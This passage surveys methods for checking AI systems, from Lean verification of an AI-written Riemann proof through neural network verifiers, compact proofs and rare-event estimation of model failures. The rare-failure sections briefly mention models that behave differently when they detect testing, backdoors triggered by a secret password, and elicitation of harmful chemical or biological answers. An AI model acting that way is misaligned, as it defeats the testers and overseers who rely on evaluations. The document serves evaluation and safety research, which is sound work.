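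The checks on the Riemann proof took such attacks into account. Lean source files can run their own code, so the Lean and Mathlib communities gave the checkers an exported copy that contained only data. Dozens of other people compiled the library and obtained the same exported file, so the result did not depend only on Sutherland's checks, which might look circular because he ran them with Claude Code, a programming tool based on Claude. By the next day, the official kernel and several independent checkers had accepted the complete proof.

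### What a valid proof leaves open

The kernel's verdict depends only on what is in the file, so it would be the same if a person had written the proof. The kernel has no access to Claude's weights or training and can't predict a word of its next answer. It also offers no assurance about Claude's next proof, let alone about what Claude does outside mathematics. The premise of the compression argument is true here, since the verifier is far smaller than Claude and contains no model of it, but that has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

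The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem is the one that people wanted. If the definition of the zeta function had been wrong, the kernel could have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore checked the statement separately. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, and experts had examined it long before anyone had a proof. Two comparison programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. People could judge whether the statement was right because it is one line long and rests on definitions that many mathematicians already used.

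This step can be controversial. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that Lean confirmed the proof was logically valid, but that mathematicians disagreed about whether it answered the original question.

Software is harder still. Companies are trying to use AI and Lean to prove that programs have no bugs, but someone must first write a formal specification of how each program should behave, as Metz explains in *Cyber Defence*. A program that meets its specification may still let attackers in through behaviour its designers didn't think to rule out. A programmer can state in Lean that a program never writes outside its own memory, and an AI system can then try to prove it. But nobody has written a comparable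 definition of advice that serves a patient's interests, so a kernel has nothing to check advice against.

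## Exact studies of small systems whose rules are fully known

Researchers know every rule or weight of some small systems and can say precisely what they want to predict or prove about them. They can compare a short model of such a system with the system itself and measure what the model leaves out.

### Computational irreducibility

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change colour at the same moment, following the same rule. In the 256 "elementary" automata, each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule consists of eight answers:

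| Pattern of three cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cell's next colour, rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle cell's next colour, rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule's number is its row of answers read in binary, so 10010010 is rule 146.

Eight bits fully describe the rule of an elementary cellular automaton, so even a tiny verifier can store it. The rule and the starting row are all the information needed to predict what the automaton will do, but working out the prediction can still take a long time. Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can predict it in many fewer steps than the system takes.

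Other automata allow a shortcut. Wolfram compares them to an idealised planet, whose position at any time follows from a formula. Under rule 22, for example, a cell turns black when exactly one of the three cells in its pattern is black. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves a formula for the number of black cells m steps after starting from a single one:

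2^b × 3^r,

where b is the number of ones in the binary form of m/2 (rounded down), and r is 1 if m is odd and 0 if it is even. After a million steps there are exactly 128 black cells, because 500,000 has seven ones in binary. Getting the same number by running the automaton would mean updating about a trillion cells.

Nobody has found a comparable formula for rule 30, which produces a pattern that looks random, and the paper leaves open whether there is one. *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (Natal and Al-saadi, 2024) describes a method that modestly reduces computing time for every automaton of this type, and tests it on rule 30. The method combines several steps into one larger rule, so the verifier needs a longer description. A rule that covers nine steps reads 19 cells and needs a table of 2^19 = 524,288 answers instead of eight. The number of steps worth combining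 grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps to be predicted, so a long run still takes a long time to predict.

Wolfram based his idea mainly on experiments, and proofs are rare. According to *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023), rule 110 is the only elementary rule known to be Turing complete, which means it can run any program encoded in its starting row. It is also inherently sequential, meaning that if a widely believed conjecture is true, even a huge number of processors working in parallel could not dramatically shorten its computations.

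A verifier can therefore contain a system like rule 110 many times over and still be surprised by its future.

### Coarse-graining

An observer may not need to know the colour of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), looked for simpler automata that correctly predict an elementary automaton's behaviour on a larger scale. Their method has three steps:

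1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a function P that turns each block into a single coarse cell.
3. Look for a second automaton, B, that does in one step to the coarse cells what the original, A, does to the blocks in N steps.

In symbols, every starting row x must satisfy

P(A^N(x)) = B(P(x)).

The two sides must agree exactly. When they do, anyone interested only in the coarse cells can run B instead of A.

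Rule 146 produces a complex, seemingly random pattern. If each block of three cells is treated as one coarse cell, which is black only when all three are black, the coarse cells follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black too.

This follows from the table. Under rule 146, two neighbouring black cells can come from 1001 or 1111, but three in a row can come only from 11111. A block of three black cells must therefore have come from nine black cells in a row three steps earlier, which are three black blocks side by side.

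This coarse model discards almost everything, because it treats seven of the eight possible blocks as the same. Yet replacing one of these seven blocks with another can change the later pattern of rule 146 over an ever wider area. If the starting row is random, a coarse cell can be black after ten coarse steps only if 63 particular cells all started black, which has a chance of about 1 in 9 × 10^18. The coarse model therefore soon predicts white everywhere, while rule 146 continues to produce its complicated pattern. The prediction is correct, but it means only that no block is completely black.

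That may be enough for someone who wants to certify the automaton. The same reasoning proves that if the starting row has no three adjacent black cells, no later row will. The proof takes a few lines and doesn't require predicting any cell's colour.

Other coarse models of rule 146 keep everything that affects its long-run behavior, but they simplify it much less. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld merged only blocks whose differences die out after a few steps. They could eliminate 652 of the 2,048 possible 11-cell blocks, about a third.

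Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary automata. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched all blocks of up to seven cells for coarse-grainings into other elementary automata. They found none for the same 16 rules, or for four others that the earlier study had coarse-grained. Nobody has proved that the 16 have no coarse-graining at any scale.

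These systems are less predictable than the figure of 240 suggests. Rule 0 turns every cell white in one step. An automaton can be coarse-grained to rule 0 whenever some block of cells can never appear after the first few steps, and the coarse model then predicts only that this block will not appear. More than half of the 56 new coarse-grainings that Song and Grochow found lead to rule 0 or to its all-black counterpart, rule 255.

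The same happens with rule 110, the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld accept as proven irreducible. Rule 110 can never produce the pattern 01010, so if a coarse cell is black only for that pattern, every coarse cell is white after the first coarse step. They call this prediction trivial, but it is true of every future row of a system that can run any program.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a more informative case in a 14-colour automaton, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, that can imitate every other cellular automaton. Albert and Culik had left parts of its rule table blank. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged, they could coarse-grain pairs of cells into a four-colour automaton in which nothing ever changes. This simpler automaton correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the more complicated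 activity around them.

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. For blocks of seven cells, a table of what happens to each block has about 2.1 million entries, or nearly 15 million bits, but a short program can generate it from an eight-bit rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld found in experiments that automata with more compressible tables were more likely to have coarse-grainings, but they could not prove the connection. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, likewise found that the proportion of elementary rules with a coarse-graining rises strongly with block size.

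If this conjecture is right, it applies to systems that repeat one short rule everywhere. A large language model also repeats the same operations many times, but with billions of different weights that hardly compress. A coarse model of such a network may still exist, but the argument about automata gives little reason to expect one.

### Proving properties of neural networks

Researchers who verify neural networks usually want to certify a property, so they can also ignore most of what the network does. One of their standard test cases is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on a yearly contest between verification programs, describes these networks. Each has about 13,000 parameters and 300 neurons in six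 layers. It takes five numbers that describe the situation, scores five possible advisories, and gives the one with the lowest score. Researchers want to prove, for example, that the network will never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

The inputs can take any value within a range, so nobody can test them all. Each neuron is a ReLU, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If someone fixes which neurons are positive and which are zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can find its highest and lowest values. Three hundred neurons have up to 2^300 such combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

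In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that considers the two cases of a neuron separately only when it can't settle the question otherwise. It proved many properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, each program had 116 seconds per question.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Großmann notes. If a network has a flaw, anyone can confirm it by running the network once on the right input, but no known method of finding that input is always fast. The difficulty arises because a network can contain a logic puzzle. One set of test cases in the competition consists of networks built from logical formulas, and the construction is simple:

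1. Represent each true-or-false variable by an input between 0 and 1.
2. For a condition such as "x or y", add a neuron that computes 1 − x − y, or 0 if that is negative. It outputs 0 if either variable is 1, and 1 if both are 0.
3. Add up these neurons for all the conditions. For inputs of 0 and 1, the total is 0 exactly when the formula is true.
4. Add neurons that detect any input strictly between 0 and 1, so that fractions don't count as solutions.

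A program that could quickly decide whether such a network ever reaches a total of 0 with proper inputs could therefore quickly solve any logic puzzle of this kind. Like Yao's result on AI policies, this result is about worst-case computing time.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can be harder still. A transformer's attention heads determine how much each earlier word contributes to processing the current one. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Pascal Bergsträßer and colleagues on transformers in which each head selects exactly one word, whereas real language models blend many. Verifying even simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

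Unlike NP-completeness, EXPSPACE-completeness rules out a fast method. In the worst cases, a verifier needs vastly more working memory than the transformer it verifies, so even a verifier as large as the transformer would fail. The proof assumes that prompts can be any length. If the developer sets a reasonable maximum length, anyone who has a bad prompt can demonstrate the flaw by running the model once, so the problem is no harder than an NP-complete one.

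### How verification programs work in practice

Many of the best programs avoid most of the 2^300 cases by calculating bounds. Suppose a network has one input, x, between 0 and 1, and two neurons that both output x. The network subtracts one neuron's output from the other's, so its final output is always 0. A program that records only that each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 will calculate a range from −1 to 1 for the final output. If it splits the input range in half and calculates bounds for each half separately, it gets a range from −0.5 to 0.5. If it records that both neurons depend on x in the same way, it gets exactly 0, but this takes more computation.

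These bounds are a short model of the network. They discard its exact outputs, as rule 128 discards the details of rule 146. The bounds can be loose and still be sound, as long as they contain every output the network can produce. If they are too loose to prove the property, the program can split the problem into smaller cases and try again.

The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with this kind of splitting. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Second place went to vibecheck, which settled 3,108. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write it over two months.

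The high success rate depends partly on the choice of questions. Nearly a third of the questions concern text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. A larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only what the small classifier does with that list. The transformers in a set of image-recognition tests have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers simplified them to make verification feasible, and these transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

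The largest network entered has 138 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth as many as a language model with a trillion. Each of the 18 questions about it is whether small changes to the pixels of a particular image can change the network's answer, and some allow changes to only one pixel. A proof would cover only that image and others very close to it. For a group of control networks with at most 4,000 parameters, the questions cover every state a machine can be in, though each state consists of only two to six numbers. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of how much a proof establishes.

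Size also does not determine how hard a network is to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers to resist small changes to their inputs, and gave the verification program α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds to check each test image. One network classified 83.5% of the images correctly. The program certified 66.0% of the images as correctly classified and safe from small changes, and ran out of time on 6.6%. A wider version of the network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the program certified only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%.

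Relusplitter rewrites a network as one that computes the same function but takes a verifier longer to check. It alters neurons that are always positive or always zero for the inputs in question so that they can be either. A short program can convert either network into the other, but getting a short proof still depends on how the network does its calculation as well as on what it calculates.

Even when every weight is known, the network's output is somewhat uncertain. Most proofs treat the weights as exact numbers, but computers round after each operation, and two computers may round differently. An output very close to the limit can therefore be acceptable on one computer and unacceptable on another. The organisers settled such cases by naming one version of one program as the reference for checking counterexamples.

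### Compact proofs

Verification programs work with any network of a suitable type and require no information about what it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether this information makes proofs shorter. Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights how it computes its answers.

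Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights. There are 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. On average, the transformers are right on 99.92% of inputs.

The networks use a simple method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, regardless of their order in the input, and then copies what it attends to into the output. If the input contains 41, 40 and two much smaller numbers, about 77% of the attention goes to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so the network outputs 41.

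Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy. Each proof combines a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design with a record of that calculation for one particular network. The record is by far the longer part, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Possible proofs range from an empty one, which guarantees only an accuracy of at least 0%, to running the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation.

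They compared 102 strategies. Averages for some of them are:

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 (about 1.4 × 10^14) | 99.92% |
| Analyse the parts of the network separately | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the parts work | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

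The 34-million-operation proof divides the network into three paths: one that determines where to attend, one that copies, and one that goes directly from the last number to the output. An attention head produces a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can cause no more error than the worst of them alone. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

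The advantage grows with longer inputs. There are about 10^18 possible lists of ten numbers, far too many to try. This proof would take only about six times as much computation for ten numbers as for four, according to the formula for how much it needs. The guarantee could be lower, though. Gross and colleagues also tested their approach on 604 networks trained on lists of other lengths.

A proof can get down to two million operations only by relying on the explanation of how the network attends and copies. Gross and colleagues measured how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers needed to describe what it treats as unknown. A proof that runs every input treats the network as an arbitrary table of 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, which leaves 2^30 numbers unexplained. The 34-million-operation proof leaves 2^14, and the two-million-operation proof leaves 2^13.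 Across the strategies, shorter proofs were associated with more understanding. When an explanation matched the network more closely, its proofs also seemed to lose less accuracy as they got shorter.

Understanding the target reduces the computing time a proof needs, but even the shortest of these proofs is not smaller than its target, because it has to read all 8,320 weights and do hundreds of operations for each one.

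### Structureless errors

The guarantees fall because no explanation accounts for every weight. Besides the part that attends to large numbers, the attention weights contain leftovers with no recognisable pattern. Gross and colleagues call the effects of these leftovers structureless errors. Removing some of the leftovers doesn't change the networks' accuracy, but a proof must still account for them. Unless the proof includes a calculation of how they combine, its guarantee must allow for the most damaging combination possible.

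Suppose a thousand leftover terms each raise or lower a score by 0.01. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the total is usually around 0.3. A proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for all thousand pointing the same way, which gives a total of 10. In a network with several layers, the worst case for one layer becomes the input to the next, and the errors multiply.

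The direct path from the last number to the output contributes almost nothing to the networks' performance. But when a proof approximated this path and bounded the remaining error using only its overall size, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. Bounding the same error more carefully raised the guarantee to 63.3% with about the same amount of computation.

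Later work has applied compact proofs to another kind of small network. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes how two research teams published explanations of networks trained on the same mathematical task, combining elements of a group. Both explanations seemed valid, but they contradicted each other. Wilson Wu and colleagues then worked out a more complete explanation and turned it into a compact proof. For networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects, the proof ran about three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, while the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee.

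Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations, because a proof shows when an explanation merely sounds convincing. But a threefold reduction is small compared with the four-million-fold reduction for the networks that find the largest number, and both kinds of network are tiny compared with a language model. Nobody has a compact proof for a network that writes text. Unexplained remainders can accumulate across such a network's dozens of layers, and most of its tasks have no exact definition of accuracy.

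A verifier could get a much more realistic figure for a large network by assuming that the leftovers are unrelated and mostly cancel out. This would be a mechanistic estimate, calculated from the weights but without a guarantee. It would be wrong if the leftovers added up instead of cancelling on the inputs that matter.

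## Estimating rare behaviour by sampling and by analysis

Developers rarely have a proof about a large network, so they rely on sampling, which means running the network on test prompts and counting the failures. Sampling requires no knowledge of how the network works, and a short calculation shows how strongly a test with no failures suggests that failures are rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails on a fraction p of all inputs and a tester draws n inputs at random. Each input passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no failures can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest remaining value satisfies

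(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 tests with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. Deployed language models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). At a billion queries a day, a 0.03% failure rate would mean 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the upper limit to one failure a day, the tester would need three billion tests with no failures.

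The target's size does not appear in this calculation. Ten thousand tests without a failure give the same limit for a network with a thousand weights as for one with a trillion, and using a larger verifier would not lower it. However, the verifier must be able to recognise a failure. If it detects only one failure in three, the limit rises to 9/n, or 900,000 failures a day.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a model fails only on one unusual kind of prompt, which makes up a millionth of ordinary traffic. Ten thousand random tests will almost certainly miss it. The failure rate in ordinary use really is low, but an attacker who discovers the prompt can make the model fail every time. A model that can tell when it is being tested also breaks the assumption, because it may behave differently in tests than in real use.

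### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered life-critical software, such as aircraft controls, that should fail less than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and by the rule of three, testers would have to run the software for three times that long without a failure to show that it meets this standard. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than 340 years.

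Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also writing in 1993, modelled how a tester's beliefs about a system's failure rate change during testing. If the tester initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the plausibility of a rate λ is proportional to e^(−λt). The chance of running another t hours without a failure at that rate is also e^(−λt). Averaging this chance over all rates, weighted by their plausibility, gives exactly 1/2, so a year of testing without a failure gives only an even chance of a second year without one.

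How much redundancy reduces the failure rate depends on whether the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if three separately written programs all fail in the same hour, and each fails once in a thousand hours. If they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places, so the programs may fail together more often than that. Butler and Finelli pointed out that testers can't confirm independence at this level without as much testing as they were trying to avoid.

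A popular chatbot receives three billion queries within days, so its users could in principle supply the trials. But any failures would already have happened by the time the trials were complete. Someone would also have to check three billion answers, and the count would start again with each new version of the model.

### Extrapolating from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether an answer was bad. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a query that is refused once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given bad behaviour. This probability can vary greatly between queries even when none of them fails in testing.

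Their method forecasts the elicitation probability of the worst query in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. The method turns each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and assumes that, among the highest scores, log n rises in a straight line with ψ. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, in which the largest values from many kinds of distribution follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. As a result, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

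For example, suppose that this factor is one half:

| Number of queries | −log Q(n) | Chance that the worst query succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 tests could conclude from this trend that a wide release would expose queries that often succeed.

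To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, with several versions of Claude as targets. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability that the target would produce one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating any answers.

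The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even these misses made little practical difference. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, the method was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. It underestimated the probability, the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the highest few.

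Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test in which they generated at least 100 answers to each query and looked for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept being shut down. When no instructions in the test set had made the assistant favour the bad option, the forecast of that option's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average.

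A harmful answer can become likely over many queries even if no single query is likely to produce one. If each of a million queries has an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

These experiments extrapolate by at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 tests to a day's traffic of a billion queries would require six. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, but when they used their forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the excess grew as they extrapolated further. They did not test what happens when the queries change, as they will when attackers adapt.

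The method also needs near misses, which are prompts that bring the model close to the rare behaviour without triggering it. If a model writes malicious code only when a prompt contains a secret password, prompts without the password may give no sign of this behaviour. The ten highest scores will then reflect unrelated features of the prompts, and the line fitted through them will not predict the malicious code that the password triggers.

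### Searching where failures are likely

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, has studied how to estimate probabilities too small to estimate by sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random prompts by a fixed procedure, such as stringing together Spanish words, and estimated how often the model would rank a particular token first.

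Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of prompt. Each method could use only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, plain sampling would almost always produce no cases, and that result doesn't distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in 10^20.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare event common in testing and then corrects the estimate to match normal use. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains three particular words, and each word appears independently in one prompt in 1,000. The failure rate is then one in a billion. A tester can generate prompts in which each word appears independently half the time, so that one prompt in eight causes a failure. Prompts with all three words are 500 × 500 × 500 = 125 million times more common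 in this test than in normal use, so the tester divides the test's failure rate of one eighth by 125 million to get one in a billion. A few dozen runs are enough for a rough estimate.

The tester has to find out which tokens raise the score of the target output. One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses the model's weights to calculate each token's effect separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk towards prompts with higher scores, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only in combination. The first method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

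The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which does not need to find a failure. They record the network's activations (its internal numbers) on ordinary prompts and estimate how often these would reach values that produce the rare output. The better method splits the last set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The result is reliable only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

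Importance sampling was the more accurate approach, and the simplest form of activation extrapolation was barely better than giving the same answer every time. But importance sampling fails when nobody can find an example of the behaviour. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. No known search could find an input that produces a chosen output, but we can estimate the probability of that output as one in 2^256 by treating the scrambling as random. A search may also miss a failure that depends on a secret password, even though the weights contain the mechanism.

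The experiments covered only single-token outputs and prompts whose tokens were chosen independently of one another. Real failures, such as a plan carried out over hundreds of steps, meet neither condition.

### Estimating from the weights

The SHA-256 estimate is mechanistic because it comes from how the function works, but it is not a proof. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this kind of reasoning with the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any digit is calculated, a reasonable estimate of their sum is 90, since each digit is 4.5 on average. Someone who works out that the first digit is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5. After all twenty calculations, the estimate reaches the true sum, 78. At each stage, the estimator treats the digits as unrelated unless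 there is a reason not to.

Reasoning about a system's structure can take far less compute than sampling when the structure is simple. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has probability 10^−18. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes only a few million runs, while sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18.

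But if the conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. Butler and Finelli saw the same danger in redundant software. ARC hopes to establish from the weights whether the conditions are independent, which tests alone could not do at such low probabilities.

### Cumulant propagation

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, 2026) presents a method that beats sampling on one family of networks. These are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights, in which every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. The task is to estimate a given network's average output over random inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

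Their method, cumulant propagation, works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Describe the inputs. Each has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the others.
2. Calculate the means, variances and correlations of the totals that reach the first layer's neurons. Each total is a weighted sum of the inputs, so these follow directly from the weights.
3. Calculate how the neurons change them. A ReLU neuron replaces negative totals with 0, so a total with mean 0 and variance 1 becomes an output with mean 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.
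4. Treat these outputs as the inputs to the next layer and repeat. The means at the last layer are the estimate.

Without the formula in step 3, estimating the value of 0.40 for a single neuron with a typical error of 0.01 would take about 3,400 random inputs.

In later layers the totals no longer follow a bell curve exactly. The method tracks the difference with cumulants, numbers that summarise the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a perfect bell curve, so they measure departures from one. In a wide network, each total is a sum of many small contributions, so these departures are small and the method can ignore the highest orders. If it tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

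Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a strict enough accuracy target, the best version of the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor of n. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU, but experiments with ReLU networks gave similar results. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, but with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

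The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that the method estimated how often a neuron's total would exceed 3. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method had an error below 30% even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that nobody has seriously optimised.

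The method can also need far more working memory than the network it analyses. A four-layer network of width 256 has about 330,000 weights, but a single layer has 2.8 million different third-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues found a more compact way to store them, though higher orders still need a lot of memory. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of entries to a contest that ARC held in 2026, includes a fourth-order calculation that ran out of memory on a machine with 122 GB. The calculation was for a 32-layer network whose weights fill about 8 MB.

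### What happens in deeper networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held the contest to improve on its own method. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledged that the method breaks down as networks get deeper, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The rules, published by the contest platform AIcrowd, allowed any approach.

The first main phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the best published entries used improved forms of sampling. According to the *census*, analytic estimates that tracked only means and variances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling on these networks. Adding third-order cumulants improved the estimates by a factor of 46 at four layers but only 1.3 at 32, where the calculation also became unstable. Each layer adds a small error to the estimated means, and later layers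 do not shrink it, so the errors accumulate. One team wrote in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that it had put most of its effort into analysis, partly because it had misread a comparison table. Its final entry used sampling and was 2.2 times better than plain sampling with the same amount of computing.

The leading samplers also used what their designers knew about the networks. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so entrants could account for an input's length with a formula and sample only its direction. Two teams independently replaced random directions with the same set of 66,048 evenly spread ones. The published entry with the smallest error, before adjusting for compute used, first roughly estimated which neurons would almost always be active or almost always be zero, then used its samples on the uncertain ones.

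This evidence is incomplete because most contestants published nothing. Two entries scored far better than any published technique could explain, but the organisers removed them in a final rescoring, according to an update to the *census*.

The second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on the ratio of depth to width. The ratio fell from 1/8 in the first phase to 1/64 in the second, which matches the four-layer networks on which the method had done well.

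### Can analysis always match sampling?

ARC conjectures that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that, given a suitable explanation of a particular network, is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. Wu and colleagues note that it would let us estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strengths and weaknesses, without having them play.

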